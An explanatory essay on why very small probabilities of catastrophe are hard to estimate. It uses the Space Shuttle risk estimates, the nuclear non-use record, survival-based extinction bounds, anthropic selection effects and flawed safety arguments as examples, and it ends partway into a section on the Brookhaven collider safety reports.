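# Very small probabilities of catastrophe: why they are hard to estimate and why people disagree about them

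## What it means to give a probability to an event that has never happened

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe means putting a number on an event that is very unlikely and very harmful, and that in the gravest cases has never happened. Engineers do this for rockets and reactors, and researchers do it for nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence, including the possibility of human extinction. Informed people often give estimates for the same event that differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and long discussion seldom brings them closer. The Space Shuttle, the crewed spacecraft that NASA flew from 1981 to 2011, is a useful first case because people inside the programme disagreed about its risk by a factor of a thousand, and it then flew often enough to show whose estimates were closer.

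The shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident. In it he compared estimates by people at NASA and its contractors of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. The estimates ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. His own estimate was "of the order of a percent".

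Contrasting engineers with managers slightly oversimplifies the disagreement, because the engineers' own estimates differed by a factor of thirty or more. For the main engines alone, Feynman collected four estimates of the chance of failure: 1 in 100,000 from NASA management, 1 in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer, 1 in 300 from engineers at NASA's Marshall centre, and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant. The managers' figure is also uncertain. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, Bryan O'Connor, then NASA's director of shuttle operations, said the agency's estimate before the accident had been 1 in 10,000.

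NASA was reluctant to produce any such number. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* reports that a study during the Apollo programme put the chance of a successful Moon mission below 5 percent, and that the agency's head stopped the work for fear of how the public would react to the figure. NASA returned to numerical estimates because it planned to launch Galileo, a spacecraft carrying plutonium, and the rules for nuclear payloads required them. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes the estimates that followed. The first contractor found that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between 1 time in 59 and 1 time in 34. The committee overseeing the contract set this record aside, citing "engineering judgment", and assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each of the shuttle's two boosters, with 1 in 10,000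 as an alternative. A second contractor, working for the Air Force, reanalysed the data and estimated about 1 in 100.

NASA's own 1985 analysis gave a fracture of the booster casing or its joints a "probability level" of 2, which a separate table in the analysis translated into the word "remote" and the number 1 in 100,000. After the accident, NASA's chief engineer told a congressional committee that he believed the real risk was 1 in 100,000, adding that this was "our design objective". Feynman had found the same ambiguity between target and estimate in a NASA document that gave the probability of success as "necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

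The shuttle flew 135 missions in all, according to NASA's *The Space Shuttle*. NASA lost a second shuttle and its crew when Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003. Two losses in 135 flights is 1.5 percent, or about 1 in 68, which is far too many for the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 to be right. If that had been the risk on every flight, the probability of two or more losses would have been about 1 in a million, compared with 39 percent at a risk of 1 in 100.

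The record of two losses in 135 flights is not enough to choose among the higher estimates. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) lists an early analysis that put the risk at 1 in 35. The probability of exactly two losses in 135 flights is 16 percent if the risk is 1 in 35 and 24 percent if it is 1 in 100.

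The 1.5 percent figure also doesn't describe any particular flight. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used the risk model NASA had by the end of the programme to estimate the risk of earlier flights. She found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, fell in steps after the accidents had exposed its main sources, and ended almost ten times lower than it began. Her estimate for the first flight, which Benjamin and colleagues reproduce, is 1 in 12. That is higher than any estimate the engineers gave Feynman, but it relies on hindsight, because her model includes what NASA learned from losing two vehicles, which nobody knew in 1981.

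### Frequency and credence

The figure of 2 in 135 is a frequency, the number of times an event happened divided by the number of times it could have happened. Anyone who doubts a frequency can check it by counting again. Many familiar risk figures are also frequencies. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, give the annual risk of death in the United States as 1 in 8 million for floods and 1 in 9 million for earthquakes.

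A credence is a person's degree of belief that something is true or will happen, stated as a probability. Before the first launch there was no frequency of shuttle losses, so every estimate of the risk was a credence. Some credences are based partly on the frequency of similar events. Feynman cited a NASA safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25, and then used his judgement to adjust it. Many of the failures were on early flights of new designs, so he thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. He added that special care in selecting and inspecting parts might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

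An estimate also depends on which past cases someone compares the new case with. Those cases are its reference class, and the rate of the event among them is the base rate. NASA officials rejected the reference class of 2,900 rocket flights, arguing that those rockets had carried no people. Much of the dispute over the probability was about whether those flights were the right ones to look at.

Human extinction has never happened, and there is no set of comparable species with known histories to borrow from, so any probability someone gives it can only be a credence. Some thinkers have doubted that a probability for a one-off event means anything; Mellers and colleagues name John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among the sceptics. Others reply that every event is unique if described closely enough, and that it joins a class only when someone decides which differences to ignore. The philosopher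 Huw Price makes a related point about the Challenger shuttle in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how public debate handles the risks of AI. The shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, so their case differs from that of a wholly new technology only in degree. That seems right, though the difference is large, because the engineers had thousands of earlier rockets whose relevance they could debate.

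The statistician David Spiegelhalter goes further in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*. He flips a coin, looks at it, covers it and asks for the probability of heads. Most people still answer one half, although nothing random remains. Their number describes what they know about the coin. Spiegelhalter thinks nearly all probabilities are like this, except in physics at the smallest scale and for a few well-controlled devices such as dice and roulette wheels. In his view, there is no true probability of rain tomorrow for a forecaster's 70 percent to match. He borrows the slogan that probability does not exist from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, objects that de Finetti denied only that probability is an objective property of the world.

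Even so, some probability judgments are better than others. In Spiegelhalter's example, someone who is 99.9 percent sure that he can fly off his roof is a bad judge of probability, and he would be proved wrong if he tried. A weather forecaster can be tested over many days, since it should rain on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast. A credence in human extinction can't be tested this way, because nobody will ever be able to collect a hundred cases and count how many ended in extinction.

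The principle of indifference gives equal probabilities to alternatives when a person has no reason to favour any of them. But ignorance alone does not determine a probability, because the result depends on how the alternatives are described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates this with an imaginary factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Indifference over lengths gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less. Such a cube has faces of at most a quarter of a square foot and a volume of at most an eighth of a cubic foot, so indifference over areas gives 1/4 and indifference over volumes gives 1/8. Catastrophes raise the same problem. Indifference between a catastrophe happening and not happening this century gives a probability of one half per century, while the same reasoning about this year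 gives one half per year, which is a much greater risk.

### Orders of magnitude, odds and Bayes' rule

The ratio between two small probabilities is usually more informative than the difference. Risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 differ by less than one percentage point, but the first is a thousand times the second. That is three orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. Over a thousand flights, a risk of 1 in 100 per flight means ten expected losses, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 means 0.01.

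Odds are another way to write a probability: the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 80 percent is odds of 4 to 1, and a probability of 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99. They are convenient because they make Bayes' rule, which governs how a credence should change when evidence arrives, into a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

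The prior is the credence a person holds before taking the evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose that someone in 1981 considers only two possibilities for the risk on each shuttle flight, the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 and the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. She trusts the managers and gives the engineers' figure a credence of 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. A safe flight has a probability of 0.99 on the engineers' figure and 0.99999 on the managers', so each one multiplies her odds by about 0.99. After the 24 safe flights before Challenger's last, her odds fall to about 1 to 126. The loss of Challenger is 1,000 times as probable on the engineers' figure as on the managers'. Multiplying her odds by this likelihood ratio gives 1,000 to 126, or about 8 to 1, which raises her credence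 in the engineers' figure to 89 percent.

Suppose a colleague initially gave the engineers a one in a million chance of being right. After applying the same rule to the same 25 flights, the colleague would still give them less than 1 chance in 1,000. Both people could revise their estimates because a shuttle had been lost, but nobody would be left to revise an estimate after human extinction.

### Which event, and over what period

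Two people's estimates can also differ by orders of magnitude because they are estimating different things. A catastrophe, in the broad sense, is any event that does very large harm, and each author has to say how large. Extinction means that no humans remain. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a loss that permanently destroys most of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which the survivors' descendants never recover. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe on any definition, but it might not cause extinction or be an existential catastrophe.

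Every extinction is an existential catastrophe and every existential catastrophe is a catastrophe, so a consistent person's probabilities cannot rise as the event gets narrower, and they may fall steeply. Someone who gives such a war a 2 percent chance this century, and thinks 1 in 200 such wars would end in extinction, gives extinction by this route a 1 in 10,000 chance. If she says "2 percent" and a friend with identical views says "1 in 10,000", they will seem to disagree by a factor of 200.

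The size of the harm also determines which probabilities are worth arguing over. Price's rule is that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it, and he compares the seven people who died on Challenger with the eight billion now alive. A 1 in 100,000 chance that all eight billion die comes to 80,000 expected deaths, while a 1 in 1,000 chance comes to 8 million, so the difference between the two probabilities matters.

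The shuttle estimates had this fault as well. The 1 in 100,000 figure in NASA's 1985 analysis was for a fracture in the booster's casing or joints, one of several ways to lose a shuttle. A later study for NASA, which IEEE Spectrum also reports, put the risk at 1 in 78, but only from launch to the release of the payload. That estimate would not cover the loss of Columbia, which broke up on its way home.

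A probability also needs a period. If the annual risk is 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through one year is 0.999, and the chance of getting through a hundred such years is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 0.905. The risk per century is therefore about 9.5 percent. One person may say "1 in 1,000" and another "about 1 in 10" and hold the same belief, because the first means per year and the second means per century. Multiplying the annual risk by a hundred gives a good approximation when the risk is small, but it becomes less accurate as the risk grows. An annual risk of 1 in 100 comes to 63 percent per century, rather than the 100 percent that multiplication would give.

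The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and that a safe year is no evidence about the risk in the next. The shuttle's risk did not stay the same, as Hamlin found. The second assumption fails for anyone who is unsure of the rate. Suppose someone is 10 percent confident that the annual risk is 1 in 100 and 90 percent confident that there is no risk. Her probability of a catastrophe in the coming year is again 1 in 1,000, but her probability of one within the century is 10 percent of 63 percent, or 6.3 percent.

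Leaving out the period can make a published probability impossible to check. IEEE Spectrum quotes a National Research Council committee's 1987 warning about NASA's planned space station. The committee wrote that if each shuttle flight had a 1 percent chance of wrecking the vehicle, the chance of losing one before the station's first phase was complete was about 60 percent. The quoted sentence doesn't give the number of flights. At 1 percent per flight, it takes about 91 flights to reach 60 percent, but the article mentions about two dozen launches to assemble the station, which would give 21 percent. The committee may have counted all the shuttle's other missions in those years, or it may have mistakenly used the loss rate at the time, 1 in 25, which does give about 60 percent over two dozen launches.

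### Where an estimate can go wrong

An estimate passes through several stages, and NASA's estimate of the shuttle's risk went wrong at each of them. The shuttle itself had a short flight record, and officials discounted the longer record of other rockets. The argument they built on the record was faulty. Hot gas had eroded a booster seal to a third of the depth at which a test seal failed, and officials called this a "safety factor of three", although the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all. The stated number came partly from a table that converted the word "remote" to 1 in 100,000. The estimate also depended on a background model, the assumptions about how the world works that people hold before they look at the details of a risk. At NASA these included the belief that crewed spaceflight was too different from uncrewed for the old failure rates to apply. The last stage is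 the exchange with people who disagree. Feynman thought that managers might have quoted the low figure to protect their funding. If they sincerely believed it, he wrote, there had been an "almost incredible lack of communication" between them and their own engineers.

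## How much a record without catastrophes can show

Before Challenger's last launch, space shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. That record was compatible with quite a high risk. If the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight is p, the chance of n safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p were 1 in 12, Hamlin's hindsight estimate for the first flight, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen 12 percent of the time.

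One way to get a limit on the risk from a clean record is to find the value of p at which the record would have been surprising, where "surprising" conventionally means a probability of 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n a 95 percent upper bound. For the 24 flights, the bound is 12.5 percent. To support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 this way, NASA would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss.

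The bound means that if the risk were 3/n or higher, a record with no catastrophes would occur at most 5 percent of the time. This doesn't mean that there is a 95 percent chance that the risk is below 3/n, because that probability also depends on a prior.

Pierre-Simon Laplace supplied one in the eighteenth century, when he asked how sure anyone can be that the sun will rise tomorrow. His rule of succession treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. After n trials without the event, Bayes' rule weights each value by (1 − p)^n, and the average of p under those weights is

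∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

If the event has happened s times in n trials, the result is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the event's frequency after adding two imaginary trials to the real ones, one with the event and one without. With no real trials, the rule gives one half, so it is the principle of indifference again, with the same weakness. Someone else might start with beliefs equivalent to 1,000 imaginary trials, one of which contained the event. Her estimate starts at 1 in 1,000 and becomes 1/(n + 1,000) after n trials without the event.

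### Eighty-one years without nuclear weapons in war

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since. If we count each year as a trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/81, or about 3.7 percent a year. Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 1/83, or about 1.2 percent. The person who started at 1 in 1,000 now estimates 1 in 1,081. The record cut the Laplace estimate by a factor of about 40 and hers by less than a tenth, but the Laplace estimate is still about 13 times hers.

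The record tells strongly against some annual risks and hardly at all against others:

| Annual risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 3.7% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The record since 1945 makes a 10 percent annual risk of nuclear catastrophe hard to defend, but it is only about 2.2 times more probable under an annual risk of 0.01 percent than under 1 percent. Someone who considered those two risks equally likely in 1945 should now be about 69 percent confident in the lower one. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, counted from 1945. Reaching the same odds between 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent would take about 3,300. People whose estimates of nuclear risk differ by a factor of a hundred can therefore agree on every fact in the record.

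The estimate also depends on the starting date. Starting a year earlier adds Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the record has one year with nuclear use in 82, and Laplace's rule gives 2/84, about twice the previous estimate. Leaving that year out makes some sense, since only one country had the bomb and it faced no retaliation, but that is a judgement about the reference class and can't be settled by arithmetic.

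Both rules also assume that every year carries the same risk, which is hard to believe of 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, cite John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the crisis were between one in three and even. Suppose the crisis carried a one-in-three risk and every other year carried none. The risk would average 0.4 percent a year, and the world would avoid nuclear war two times out of three. A count of years without nuclear war can't distinguish that history from one with a small, steady risk. To tell them apart, people turn to near misses such as the crisis itself, which they interpret in very different ways.

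### Testing a system that should almost never fail

Engineers meet the same limit when they try to show that software is safe. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

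They consider an observer with no prior opinion about a program, who has watched it run for T hours without a failure. If the program fails at some constant but unknown rate, the observer's probability that it will run for a further t hours is

T/(T + t)

So after any run without failure, there is an even chance that the program will last as long again. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years. The formula is Laplace's rule applied to continuous time instead of separate trials. For the nuclear record, it gives a probability of 1/82 that someone will use a nuclear weapon in war in the next year, and 1/2 in the next 81 years.

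Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, reach the same conclusion without a prior in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target is ten times stricter, a one in a billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, or an average of one failure every 10 billion hours. A laboratory testing a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

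Repairing the program as faults appear doesn't help much, because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures and miss the rare ones. Butler and Finelli took a program from an earlier experiment, fitted a trend to its failure rate as programmers removed the first six bugs, and extended the trend to the target rate. The programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures would give confidence that it hadn't.

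The strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials rather than the time they take. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing could reach their target in 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, if a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second. Tests of flight control can't be sped up this way because it already handles ten or more inputs a second. International politics can't be sped up either, so each year of observation adds only one year to the record.

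An engineer can try to make up the difference with other evidence, such as a development method that has always worked. Littlewood and Strigini also apply Laplace's rule to this evidence. If a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, the chance that the eleventh falls short is still 1 in 12. Suppose the requirement is a median of a million hours before failure, and the budget covers a thousand hours of testing. To conclude that a product meets this requirement, the observer must more or less believe that it does before the test begins.

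*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), by the same two authors, revisits the argument. It reports that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the weak point was now whether the test equipment would reliably recognise a failure. The lowest probability anyone can justify claiming depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect. The paper objects to readers who took the earlier argument to set a fixed limit on such claims, such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

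### Two hundred thousand years of human survival

The record for natural hazards is much longer. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set out to bound the risk of human extinction from all natural causes together, including causes nobody has thought of. Humanity's survival record covers all of these causes, because extinction from any of them would have ended it. Adding up the risks from known hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, would miss the unknown ones.

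The method is the rule of three with different thresholds. If extinction has a constant annual rate μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. A rate of 1 in 87,000 a year would give a species a 10 percent chance of lasting that long, and a rate of about 1 in 14,000 would give it a one in a million chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural extinction risk is probably below the first rate and almost certainly below the second. The usual 5 percent threshold would give a rate of about 1 in 67,000.

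They get a tighter bound, 1 in 870,000, from the 2 million years since the genus *Homo* appeared. That figure deserves less trust because the genus includes *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis*, which died out, so counting 2 million years of unbroken survival means following only the line that led to living people. Still, other evidence suggests that the natural risk is low. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the highest extinction rate they cite for typical mammals is 1.8 per million species-years. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years.

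All these figures are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far below them. They apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over the period. The 200,000 years include only 81 years with nuclear weapons and none with the technologies of the next century, so almost none of the record is evidence about the risks from either. The 95 percent bound from the nuclear record alone is about 2,500 times higher than the one for natural extinction, because the record is that much shorter.

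Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that the risks people have created are probably larger than the natural ones. As an illustration, they multiply Kennedy's one in three estimate of the chance of nuclear war by an assumed 0.1 percent chance that such a war would cause extinction. The result for 1962 is 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk, but the comparison depends on the assumed 0.1 percent. The bound is more useful for hazards that modern life may have made worse. Anyone who claims that a naturally occurring disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must hold that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tighter bound.

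### When only survivors can look

Engineers are still around to count crashes, but nobody would be left to record human extinction. Anyone who examines humanity's record will therefore find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was high or low. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because only survivors can examine the record. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) points out that people can reasonably expect a vast catastrophe in the future, but can't expect to find traces of one in their past, because it would have prevented their existence.

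Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, concluded that life's survival for nearly 4 billion years gives a false sense of security. Even if something sterilised the average region of space every 10,000 years, they argued, observers would still find themselves on a planet that had happened to survive. They looked for evidence that doesn't depend on Earth's own survival. The other planets in the solar system and many very old stars still exist, which limits how often most imaginable processes can destroy such bodies.

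That check does not work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state. The destruction would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date at which Earth formed. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions would remain intact for long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed early. Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated that if the average time to destruction were 1.1 billion years, only 1 observer in 1,000 would live on a planet that formed as late as Earth. Their upper bound is therefore about one such event per billion years. It does not cover disasters that depend on human technology, although they extended it to particle accelerators using a safety report that compared accelerator collisions with natural ones.

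In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), the physicist Adrian Kent objected to the first version of the argument because an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. Frequent asteroids would therefore destroy planets that formed early and late alike, and a late formation date would be no evidence against them. The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to vacuum decay, which would also stop planets from forming. The revised paper uses the formation date only for catastrophes that the other checks don't cover, chiefly vacuum decay.

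Selection can also affect estimates for disasters that some people would survive. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) consider a supervolcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in each million years and a 10 percent chance of leaving any humans alive. Of 1,000 inhabited planets, 500 would have the eruption within a million years, and people would survive on 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption gives 550 surviving populations, of which 50, or 1 in 11, would find an eruption in their past. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. This factor is larger for deadlier events and has no limit for events that nobody could survive. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in a historical record as a guide to such events. They expect the bias when estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and nearby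 stellar explosions are based mainly on traces left on Earth. Counting asteroids directly with telescopes avoids much of the problem.

### Whether survivors may use their record

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues that this conclusion is mistaken because the factor of 5.5 is the correct answer to a different question. It describes what survivors will find if the chance of an eruption is known to be 1 in 2. Real investigators know what they have found and want to infer the chance, so they must also consider how unlikely they would have been to survive if the chance were high.

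Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 on a million planets and 1 in 11 on another million, and that 11 periods pass. As before, 10 percent of populations survive an eruption.

| | Chance of 1 in 2 | Chance of 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Populations alive after 11 periods | 1,400 | 391,000 |
| Of these, populations that find exactly one past eruption | 540 | 38,600 |

An investigator who finds one eruption in 11 periods has a record shared by 39 percent of survivors on the dangerous planets and 10 percent of those on the safer ones. The record alone therefore favours the higher chance by about 4 to 1, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But survival favours the lower chance by about 280 to 1, because so few populations on the dangerous planets survive. Together, the evidence favours the lower chance by 72 to 1, and that chance, 1 in 11, is the frequency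 the investigator observed. Thomas compares ignoring the survival evidence to reading a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

How much the record shows then depends on whether people may count their own survival as evidence or must take it for granted. An old analogy supports taking it for granted. Someone who fishes with a net full of six-inch holes and catches only large fish has learned nothing about whether the pond has small ones. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has holes. If its maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are evidence that there are no small fish.

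Thomas's main argument uses an observer on Mars, whom no eruption on Earth could kill. She learns the whole history of Earth, including that its people are still alive, and she can clearly use their survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A person on Earth with the same information differs from her only in knowing that he is the one on Earth. Thomas sees no reason why knowing this should change the person's estimate of how rare fatal eruptions are.

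It is hard to name anything that the Martian may take into account but the person on Earth should ignore, so Thomas seems to have the stronger argument on this point. He admits that his argument rests on a disputed assumption, which is that people should match their credence to a known chance in ordinary situations, where they already know who they are. Some theories start instead from a person who doesn't yet know which of all the people in the world he is. On those theories, the number of people who would exist under each outcome can affect the answer, and even the Martian's reasoning is no longer straightforward.

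In the best-studied cases the choice makes little difference. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that a species might need a long time to develop science, so that only species with long records would examine them. They modelled this in four ways. If a species had even a small chance of developing science early, their bounds rose by less than a factor of two, because a high extinction rate would leave mainly species that had developed science unusually fast, and these would find short records. The bound failed only when science needed a nearly fixed time close to 200,000 years, which they considered implausible. Thomas argues that no correction was needed. For vacuum decay, he would use the age of the universe directly, which gives an average time to destruction of at least 4.5 billion years, compared with Tegmark and Bostrom's lower bound of 2.5 billion at the same level of confidence.

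The nuclear record is also largely free of the problem if the event is any use of a nuclear weapon in war, since most such uses would leave plenty of people to record them. The dispute applies to a war that killed everyone. But even if Thomas is right that survivors may use every year of their record, that record is only 81 years long.

### Extrapolating from smaller events

Small disasters are more common than large ones and leave survivors who can record them, so researchers often estimate the rate of the largest disasters from the pattern among smaller ones. This works only if the counts are reliable and the same pattern continues beyond the largest event on record. Counts can be unreliable even for natural hazards. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list two published estimates for eruptions of at least 1,000 cubic kilometres: one every 1.1 million years and one every 17,000 years.

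Wars are the best-known case. Their sizes roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size divides the number of wars at least that large by the same factor. Aaron Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, fitted this pattern to wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to test whether the lack of very large wars since 1945 shows that the world has become more peaceful. His models, in which the chance of a war of any given size stays constant, produce quiet periods of that length often enough that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

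Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2016), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examined about 2,000 years of conflicts and also found no sign of a decline. They argued that the average size of past wars is far below the average we should expect, because so much of the expected harm comes from wars larger than any yet seen. A simple power law with a slope like this has an infinite average, but a war can't kill more people than exist, so Cirillo and Taleb capped the size of a war in their model at the world's population.

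The result of an extrapolation depends heavily on the slope. Suppose a war has already killed 10 million people, and we want the probability that it will kill at least 8 billion, 800 times as many. If the number of wars above a given size falls with the square root of that size, which is close to Clauset's fit, the probability is 1 in 28. If the number falls in proportion to size, the probability is 1 in 800. A few dozen large wars are too few to estimate the slope precisely, and no observed war has come close to killing 8 billion people.

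The line may also not continue beyond the data. The wars that determine its slope were fought almost entirely without nuclear weapons. Those weapons may have made large wars rarer by making governments afraid to start them, and they have certainly made it possible to kill far more people in a day. Either change would bend the line where there are no data, and we can't estimate from the older wars by how much.

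## How the chance of a mistaken argument limits a very low estimate

A record of n safe trials can't show that a risk is much below 3/n, so anyone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion usually has to get that number from an argument, such as a chain of physical reasoning, a computer model or an inference from astronomical observations. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that the number is then the probability of catastrophe only if the argument is sound. Careful people publish seriously flawed arguments far more often than one time in a billion.

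If X stands for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X|A), and its readers have to supply the rest.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the reader's estimate, and the possibility of a sound one adds just under one in a billion. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. Refining the report's figure would hardly help, because even cutting it to one in a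 trillion would lower the total by only about 0.1 percent.

The correction matters only when the estimate is very low. With the same two guesses about flaws, an estimate of 10 percent becomes 9.99 percent, while an estimate of zero becomes one in a million.

### Theory, model and calculation

The figure of 1 in 1,000 for a flawed argument comes partly from retraction rates. Ord and colleagues cite Cokol and colleagues, who found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers and estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction, so the rate of flaws may be higher. But some retractions are for misconduct, and physicists may make fewer mistakes than biomedical researchers.

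A single rate for all arguments is crude, so Ord and colleagues look separately at an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer might take Newton's account of gravity as the theory. The model would consist of the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies, along with decisions such as whether to include the other planets. The calculations would then give a probability of impact. The theory and model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. The probability that the whole argument is sound is

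P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculations correct)

If these are 99.9, 99 and 99.9 percent, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 1.2 percent, most of it from the model.

Nobody has good statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use error rates from other fields. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 percent of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained a mistake, usually in rounding or copying. Ord and colleagues think figures like these make it reasonable to assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. Software errors can also stay hidden until conditions become extreme. Programmers used a standard Java search routine for nine years before anyone found that it failed on very large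 lists.

Their example of a bad model comes from Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. The designers understood the relevant nuclear physics, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

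Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. In the nineteenth century, he calculated from the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. His calculation left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the problem. The probability that a theory is adequate is the hardest of the three to estimate because nobody can list the discoveries still to come.

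### The safety reports on the Brookhaven collider

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that the collisions would create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract and absorb one nucleus after another until it consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think that no such object exists, but they also wanted evidence that did not depend on those reasons.

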